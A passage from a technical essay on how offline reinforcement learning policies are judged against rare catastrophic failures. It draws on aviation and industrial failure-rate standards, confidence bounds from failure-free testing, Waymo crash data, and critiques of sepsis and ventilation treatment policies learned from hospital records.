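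Another method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a network to predict the new policy's expected return. Omi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Paine and colleagues as showing that the method can often rank policies without new trials. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method substantially overestimated returns in several domains of the same study and needed online trials to tune its settings. Both can be right, because a method can put policies in the correct order while overestimating all of their returns. The correct order is enough to choose the policy with the highest mean return, but not to check whether a policy meets a safety limit.

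Fellows and colleagues propose training several models of the environment on the log, simulating the policy in each and taking the median predicted return. On standard robot tasks, their method's average error was less than a quarter of fitted Q evaluation's. They present this as a contribution to safety, and write that where failures endanger human life, agents must have near-optimal expected returns. Policy B has a near-optimal expected return even with its disasters, which lower its mean by one point in 100. An estimate of the mean that is off by one point therefore can't distinguish B from a policy that never fails.

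### The case for mean scores

Fu and colleagues had good reasons to score methods in a simulator. Real-world tests are hard to standardize, and the team judged off-policy evaluation not yet reliable enough. In a 2017 contest on placing advertisements, the off-policy estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, even though the dataset was of unprecedented size. With a shared simulator and a single score, any laboratory can easily compare its method with everyone else's.

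The mean also uses every episode, while a tail statistic depends on only a few. Many methods still fail so often that the mean is enough to show it, and there is little point in measuring their one-in-1,000 accidents. In one large maze in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), for example, the best of 13 methods reached the goal in 71% of episodes, and 11 succeeded less than half the time.

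Adding tail statistics to D4RL would not necessarily reveal much about accidents either, because Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explore randomness in the environment in depth. For example, a simulator with no wet floors can't show how often a robot would slip on one, however many episodes are run.

These arguments justify ranking algorithms by their mean scores, but not leaving out failures, because researchers have already run the episodes needed to count them. Jackson and colleagues record the return of every test episode. The protocol in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* provides 6,000 test episodes per environment from eight training runs. Reporting how many episodes ended in a fall or a collision would add one column to the results table.

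## Which failure rates are tolerable and how to demonstrate them

Even if researchers published a count of falls and collisions, readers would need a standard to judge it by. Aviation, industrial control and road traffic all have one, and the strictest allows each kind of catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets such a standard can be much harder than setting it, because the necessary tests would take too long.

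### One in a billion flight hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by severity and gives a range of acceptable probabilities for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
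| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

By this definition, a fall that only wrecks a warehouse robot isn't catastrophic.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that accidents caused by these systems should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

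The number of catastrophes to expect at such a rate depends on exposure. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A failure condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time. If the type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 7.5.

The FAA does not accept a calculated catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that such a failure can occur. It also does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so a neural network with sole control of the steering would be hard to certify.

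### Targets for safety functions and for cars

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets separate failure limits for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency stop, and for those that work continuously.

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
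| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level for a function that rarely acts by dividing the accident rate they can tolerate by the rate at which the function has to act. Suppose a warehouse robot needs its emergency stop once a year, and the owner tolerates one fall in 500 years. The stop may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires SIL 2. An owner with 100 such robots who tolerates one fall in 500 years across all of them needs a stop that fails at most once in 50,000 demands, which requires SIL 4.

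Automated driving is usually judged against the human crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 222 billion miles of human driving, excluding freeways, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Per million miles, a driver was involved in 4.06 police-recorded crashes, including 1.49 with injuries and about 0.022 with a death. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the fatal crash rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about five times the total that Concorde's regulators allowed for all system failures.

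Human driving is a lenient standard because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a vehicle isn't "safe" merely because it crashes less often than people do. They still defend the comparison because it shows what would change if the vehicle replaced human drivers as they actually drive.

### The rates that learning papers call safe

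Limits in offline safe RL are much looser. FISOR's tests, among the strictest on the DSRL benchmark, limited the total cost of an episode to 5 or 10. If an episode represented an hour of work and each violation had a cost of 1, a limit of 5 would allow violations at 5,000 times the rate that aviation accepts for minor failures.

This comparison is a little unfair, since a violation in a simulator may only mean that a robot crossed a marked zone. Loose limits are also useful because methods are easy to rank after a few dozen episodes when violations are frequent. But meeting these limits falls far short of meeting a limit on catastrophes.

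Designs that ask a mentor for help limit the total probability of catastrophe over a job or lifetime. A 1% probability over 10,000 hours averages 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about twice the rate of fatal crashes in human driving and 1,000 times the aviation limit for one failure condition. If 1,000 robots each run such a job, the expected number of catastrophes is ten.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, so that

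(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, log(1−p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 500 test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.6% per episode. This is a lot of testing for one policy, but it can't rule out that the policy destroys an average of one robot every 200 episodes.

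The same formula applies to hours of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use it to calculate the failure-free record that each level of IEC 61508 requires. At SIL 4, a function that acts on demand needs 30,000 failure-free demands, and a continuous one needs 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. Demonstrating the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night.

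Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

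### What changes the count

A single failure raises the upper limit by more than half. The table shows how the limit after 500 episodes and the miles required by Kalra and Paddock's test change with the number of failures.

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit after 500 episodes | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 275 million |
| 1 | 0.9% | 435 million |
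| 2 | 1.3% | 578 million |
| 3 | 1.5% | 711 million |

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the warehouse's software records only one fall in ten, n trips without a recorded fall support an upper limit of 30/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

Testing many policies and keeping one that passes weakens the evidence as well. A policy that fails in 0.6% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing a 500-episode test without a failure. If researchers test 20 such policies, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. They need to test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

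Strictly speaking, a software update resets the trial count to zero, because the old trials tested a different program. Developers can count the old trials only if they have a separate reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. This is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining on a few new examples can change its output in unrelated situations.

A change of conditions has the same effect. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its job. This combination never occurs in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new application. They also describe a system that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developers had tried to avoid any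 dependence on GPS.

This condition is especially important for offline RL, because a new policy affects which inputs it receives. A robot that learned from a million safe trips by human drivers still starts with no trials of its own, because it turns at different points and reaches different positions than the drivers did.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the failure rates aviation requires. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are the ones that appear most rarely.

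Littlewood and Strigini also show how little a clean record says about the future. An observer who starts out regarding all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another T hours without one at

t/(t+T).

When T = t, this probability is one half. To be 99% sure that a robot will get through the next 10,000 hours, this observer would need to have watched it for 990,000 hours.

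Regulators therefore also examine how developers built the system. According to a licensing guide for nuclear software on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, it is widely accepted that safety assessment must consider how developers specified, designed and wrote the program, as well as tests of the finished code. A research report published by ONR concludes that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

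The FAA recognizes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", in which they write down every requirement, check that the list is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it. This suits ordinary software better than a learned policy. Engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement behind it, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data, and no particular weight corresponds to a given requirement.

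### Testing where failures are likely

Several methods need less testing, but each requires an extra assumption. One is to concentrate tests on dangerous situations. Suppose the warehouse robot falls only on wet floors, which it meets on one trip in 1,000. To show that it falls on fewer than one trip in 100,000, engineers would need 300,000 ordinary trips without a fall. If they test only on wet floors, they need to show a fall rate below 1% there, which takes 300 trips without a fall. To rely on this result, they must know how often floors are wet and that the robot never falls on dry ones.

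Importance sampling generalizes this idea. Here it reweights test situations, whereas off-policy evaluation uses it to reweight logged actions. Testers draw situations x from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, although in real use they occur with distribution p. The estimated failure rate is the average of

(p(x)/q(x)) · (1 if the policy fails in x, otherwise 0).

If f(x) is the probability of failure in situation x, this estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). But f is unknown, and a good policy fails so rarely that its own tests provide little data on where it fails.

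Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a network to predict failures, using data from weaker versions of the same agent that fail more often, such as those from earlier in training. They then used its predictions to help choose test situations. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot, this method found failures and estimated their rates several orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

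The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker versions. If the agent has a new kind of failure to which the predictor assigns a very low probability, testers will almost never draw the situations that cause it. The estimate is still correct on average, because such a failure gets a very large weight when it is drawn, but until then the estimated rate is too low.

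An adversarial search can also look for failures without estimating their rate. Each failure it finds is useful for repairs, but the number it finds depends on how good the search is, so finding none doesn't give an upper limit like 3/n on the failure rate.

### Prior evidence, proofs and monitors

Developers usually have some reason to trust a system before they test it. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the worst case over all prior distributions that agree with those beliefs. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work that combines a system's operating record with evidence that it contains no faults.

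Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system can never fail catastrophically, and claim nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, all of that 10% lies just above the target rate ε. After n hours without a failure, the probability that the system misses its target is

0.1·(1−ε)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1·(1−ε)ⁿ).

Suppose we are 90% sure that a system has no dangerous errors, and that otherwise it fails catastrophically at a rate of ε per hour. The probability that it has such errors drops to 5% after about 0.75/ε hours without a failure, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is still 85,000 years. Nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior belief, which one catastrophic failure would disprove. It is also difficult to be 90% sure that a neural network has no dangerous errors.

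Formal verification avoids sampling by proving a property for every situation in a defined set. For example, a proof might show that at any speed up to 2 metres per second, the robot's controller stops it before the edge. The proof covers infinitely many positions and speeds, including some that would never have been tested. But it applies to a mathematical model of the robot. If the model assumes a minimum amount of friction and the polished floor has less on one day in 1,000, the proof does not cover that day.

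A runtime monitor watches the policy during operation and, when it detects danger, switches to a simple fallback, such as stopping in an aisle, which must itself be safe. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Developers can test the policy for 300,000 hours and, separately, the monitor in 30,000 dangerous situations. A fleet of 100 robots could complete the policy test in about four months.

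This estimate assumes that the policy and the monitor fail independently. If dirt on a shared camera causes 1% of the policy's errors and also blinds the monitor, the rate of undetected errors is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. To rule out common causes by observation, the developers would have to watch the monitor handle 30,000 real errors by the policy. At one error in 100,000 hours, that takes 3 billion hours, the amount of testing they hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several independently written versions of a program side by side. Developers can save time by provoking errors, but they then have to assume that the monitor would respond to real errors in the same way.

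### The record of a driverless fleet

The robotaxi company Waymo has published the most complete real-world record for a control system that relies heavily on machine learning. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with human drivers' crashes in police records, counting only surface streets in the same areas. It weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report.

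| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, but even its 95% upper limit is roughly 0.03 per million miles.

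In an independent study, Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result by reading the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes judged reportable over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. The comparison covers only Waymo because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

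Part of the reduction in injuries is there because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The empty cars can't explain the airbag figures, since Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

There is still too little data to judge Waymo's rate of fatal crashes. The fleet's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If none of the three or so crashes in its category of serious injury or death was fatal, the 95% upper limit is 0.011 fatal crashes per million miles, half the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found. If all three were fatal, the limit is 0.029, above the human rate. Waymo also lists crashes as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time, and with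 so few events, one or two of these could change the conclusion.

Human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate, Waymo would need to have had no more than one over that distance. If its cars' true rate were half the human rate, they would have only about a 20% chance of passing this test.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would make the results less precise, and points out that studies of automatic braking do the same. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect, but it doesn't show that the latest version is safe. If the miles came equally from ten versions, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 0.11 per million miles even for a version with no fatal crashes, which is five times the human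 rate. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow, so it provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

Waymo therefore decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by testing it against a set of acceptance criteria and preparing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. It uses crash statistics only after release, to check whether that process works.

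## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers who learn treatment policies from hospital records usually have to judge them by the outcomes of patients who were treated in other ways, because trying an untested policy on patients would be unethical. Their standard example is sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much can also do harm.

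In medicine, maximizing expected return and avoiding catastrophe can be almost the same goal. If the reward is +1 when a patient survives and −1 when the patient dies, with no discounting, the expected return is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of death, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest probability of death. But a policy that saves ten patients and kills one who would have recovered still improves the average. Researchers also can only estimate p from the records of patients whose treatments were chosen by doctors, not by the policy.

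### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, from the public MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

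A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 patient states. In each state the learner chose among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 combinations. It received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different samples of the data and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Selecting a policy by its lower bound is a form of pessimism about expected return.

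In the other hospitals, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

The estimate of 84.5 points for the policy looks too high. Records in the Boston data average about 14 steps, and over 14 steps discounting reduces the reward for certain survival to about 88 points. If the other hospitals' records are about as long, the doctors' 56.9 points correspond to a mortality of roughly 18%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 points would mean that only about 2% would die. The study compares average values and mortality rates, and does not count how often the policy recommended a dangerous dose.

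### How difficult cases drop out

The estimate came from weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. To avoid giving the other patients zero weight, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Even so, if a doctor was equally likely to give the recommended dose or another one, giving the other one makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

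*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) reports that a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. The researchers argue that the method ignores difficult cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the estimated value of the doctors' treatment but hardly affects the estimate for a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

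Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the system on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum. They are therefore objecting to too little treatment, not to rare excessive doses. They also blame the four-hour time steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step, so the data may show a normal average alongside a dose of vasopressor, and the system may learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. They say that the system almost completely ignores sudden collapses, which are rare in the data.

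In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers replied that the no-drug policy looks good only because its estimate is based on the healthiest patients. Their own policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so they saw no sign of the same bias. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a small part of the data and a single hand-picked patient. They stressed that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

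The reply shows that the policy is not simply avoiding treatment, but difficult cases can still drop out of the evaluation when the policy recommends more of a drug than the doctor gave. The developers also simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and the predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This confirms that the model predicts average mortality accurately for the treatment patients received, but it doesn't test the doses that the AI Clinician would change.

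### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) shows how few patients such an estimate can depend on. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, learned a sepsis policy from similar data, also with 750 states, and tested it on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those 25 were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

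With 25 patients and no harmful events, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is 11%, so an evaluation of this size could fail to detect that a policy seriously harms one patient in ten.

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that almost never appeared in their records. Pessimism in offline RL is designed to correct this kind of error.

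Pessimism helps much less with confounding, which occurs when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk of death by a quarter, from 40% to 30% for severe cases and from 4% to 3% for mild ones. If 90% of treated patients are severe cases but only 10% of untreated patients are, mortality is 27.3% with the drug and 7.6% without it. If the data don't include severity, a learning algorithm will estimate that the drug raises the risk of death. A larger dataset shrinks the uncertainty penalty but doesn't correct this error.

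Gottesman and colleagues also criticize a popular check that plots mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. Researchers take it as evidence for the policy if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, but Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received. Komorowski and colleagues had used a plot of this kind to support the AI Clinician.

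The recommended treatments can even depend on how the computer groups the patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Staying close to what doctors do

Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors have used often enough for researchers to evaluate. The AI Clinician already had such a filter, which excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the data. More than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, but not in the other 237.

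This filter excludes doses that nobody has tried, but five uses are too few to show that a dose is safe. If the records show five uses of a dose and no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harm is still 45%.

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) uses conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead of a fixed cut-off. Its system, DeepVent, chooses among seven levels for each of three ventilator settings: the volume of each breath, the proportion of oxygen, and the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out. The reward is +1 if the patient survives for 90 days and −1 otherwise, with small rewards along the way based on changes in a standard score of illness severity.

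For the pressure setting, DeepVent mostly recommended 0 to 5 centimetres of water, the range doctors used most. A similar learner without CQL's penalty spread its recommendations up to 15, which doctors rarely used. Kondrup and colleagues regard DeepVent's range as safer because studies have linked high pressure to complications. Because the doctors' usual practice was cautious, avoiding unfamiliar actions also avoided a known danger. But a setting within the normal range can be wrong for a particular patient, and a plot of how often the system chooses each setting doesn't reveal such errors.

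DeepVent's estimated value was 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the doctors. A policy trained only to copy the doctors scored 0.572. It may have scored higher than the doctors because copying removed some of their erratic decisions, but the evaluation method, fitted Q evaluation, could also have overestimated every learned policy. The doctors' figure came directly from their patients' outcomes.

The discount factor is also a concern. Kondrup and colleagues chose γ = 0.75 for training after tuning. Over a full 72 hours, or 18 steps, this reduces the weight of the final reward at the first decision to 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. Early decisions therefore depend much more on the small intermediate rewards than on whether the patient lives.

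More recent systems add other safeguards. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, combine Q-learning with conformal prediction, a method that measures how uncertain a prediction is, to make their policy more cautious with unfamiliar patients. They report that, judging by hospital records, the policy consistently stays within clinically safe ranges and improves 90-day survival. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the patient's history to CQL and tests the policy on digital twins, computer simulations of patients. Such a test can predict the effects of treatments that no doctor in the records tried, but it can't reveal complications that the simulation leaves out.

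### Counting dangerous recommendations

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four situations in which a particular decision is probably unsafe. They then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made that decision. The table gives the definition of each situation and how often doctors made the decision in question across 984,269 data points. Blood pressure is in millimetres of mercury.

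| Situation | Unsafe decision | Share of all data points | Doctors' unsafe decisions in this situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 2.9% | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less, low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 0.07% | 54% |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 1.0% | 37% |

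Doctors made one of these decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician made one at 20,079, about 6% fewer. It did better than the doctors in three of the four situations, but the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error. This reduced the count to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

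The retrained system still gave unsafe advice about once in 52 decisions. A large enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty. Hospital staff know the patient's blood pressure and the recommended dose before anyone acts, so a simple rule could block all of these unsafe recommendations. But a strict rule would also block some good decisions. Festor and colleagues point out that there is no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, and some patients need high pressure, for example after a brain injury.

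For the same reason, the counts don't show how many patients were injured. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time, often in patients who were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it deliberately. The test also covers only four hazards, all of which the experts knew about in advance.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These numbers are hard to believe. If survival is still worth 100 points and death −100, a value of 99.5 means that almost nobody dies, and a value of 0 means that about half of the doctors' patients do. The count of unsafe decisions is more informative, and it directly measures harmful advice, which the original evaluation did not do.

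### Medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. They call a patient's state a dead-end if the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A patient can enter a dead-end hours or days before death.

To find these states, they define an MDP in which death gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discounting. Let Q_D(s,a) be the highest expected return after treatment a in state s. It lies between −1 and 0, and Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for every state and treatment,

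−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D.

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D is the probability of immediate death, and M_D is the probability that the patient dies later by bad luck despite the best possible care. Their sum is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a. In a dead-end, the sum equals 1 for every treatment.

The value then limits how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

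π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability 80%, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. If death is certain, the policy must never choose it.

This rule excludes treatments that are certain to be fatal and limits the use of very dangerous ones, but it does almost nothing to prevent rare disasters. A treatment with a 10% risk of death can be chosen up to 90% of the time, so a policy can accept a 9% chance of death at a single decision even if a harmless alternative exists. A treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 can be chosen up to 99.9% of the time.

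In practice, Fatemi and colleagues use the values to warn doctors. One neural network estimates Q_D, and another estimates Q_R, the best achievable chance of recovery. A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75. A patient's state gets one if the median values over all 25 treatments meet the same thresholds. They use the median because the highest of 25 estimates could easily be an error. A red flag means the patient is at high risk. Death would be unavoidable only if Q_D were −1 for every treatment.

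### Warnings before death

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. Because deaths are a small part of the data, they supplemented every 62 ordinary training samples with two final steps from patients who died. This helps the networks learn about deaths but can raise the estimated risk, so the outputs are better read as risk scores than as exact probabilities.

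The test included 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. Twenty-four hours before death, the system red-flagged more than 12% of the treatments the dying patients received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Up to 48 hours before death, it identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

Survivors far outnumber deaths, so even a low false-positive rate can make a large share of the warnings false. Across the whole test group, the 48-hour figures would mean about eight correct warnings and five false ones. If doctors took a warning to mean that treatment was useless, the five wrongly flagged patients could die as a result. Fatemi and colleagues state that nobody should use the system to withhold care or treat a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

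Long-lasting flags were more reliable. About 33% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. But the system missed many patients early on, since 89.3% of those who died had no flag in their first eight hours.

Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, lining up their records at the moment of the first flag. The two groups looked similar until then, but afterwards the survivors improved and the others deteriorated quickly. The treatments patients received had lower estimated values than the best fifth of the available options, which Fatemi and colleagues take as a sign that better treatments were available.

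That conclusion depends on the network's estimates for treatments those patients did not receive. The network was trained without pessimism, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably still extrapolates beyond the data. They also note that its usual error is to overestimate values, which makes treatments look safer than they are.

Decisions to stop treatment create another difficulty. In this study, "death" can mean the point at which staff disconnected life support or a patient asked for treatment to end. If doctors always stop treatment in a certain state, every patient recorded in that state dies, and the state looks like a dead-end even if further treatment would have saved some of them. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients from the AI Clinician's data because their doctors were no longer trying to prolong life.

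### A more cautious warning system

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this work by estimating the whole distribution of returns and basing the warnings on its CVaR instead of its mean. They also add CQL's penalty for unfamiliar treatments. On average, their system warned of danger 10 hours earlier than the original method and increased detection by 20%.

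A patient either dies, for a return of −1, or survives, for a return of 0. If the probability of death is p, the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is −p/0.1, as long as p is at most 10%. A CVaR threshold of −0.25 therefore flags every treatment with at least a 2.5% risk of death, whereas the same threshold on expected return flags those with at least a 25% risk. With perfect estimates, changing the expected-return threshold to −0.025 would flag the same treatments as the CVaR threshold. Any further advantage has to come from better estimates or from the penalty.

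The penalty is useful if doctors avoid a treatment because it is dangerous. But the system flags a patient's state when the median treatment looks bad, so it could also flag a state because doctors have rarely tried most of the 25 options there. More sensitive warnings are worth having when a false alarm only leads a doctor to take another look, but they are more dangerous if it leads the doctor to withhold a treatment the patient needs.

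Both dead-end systems estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself, unlike policies scored only by average return. Their tests measured how well the warnings predict death, but did not establish whether following the warnings would prevent it.

### When to start vasopressin

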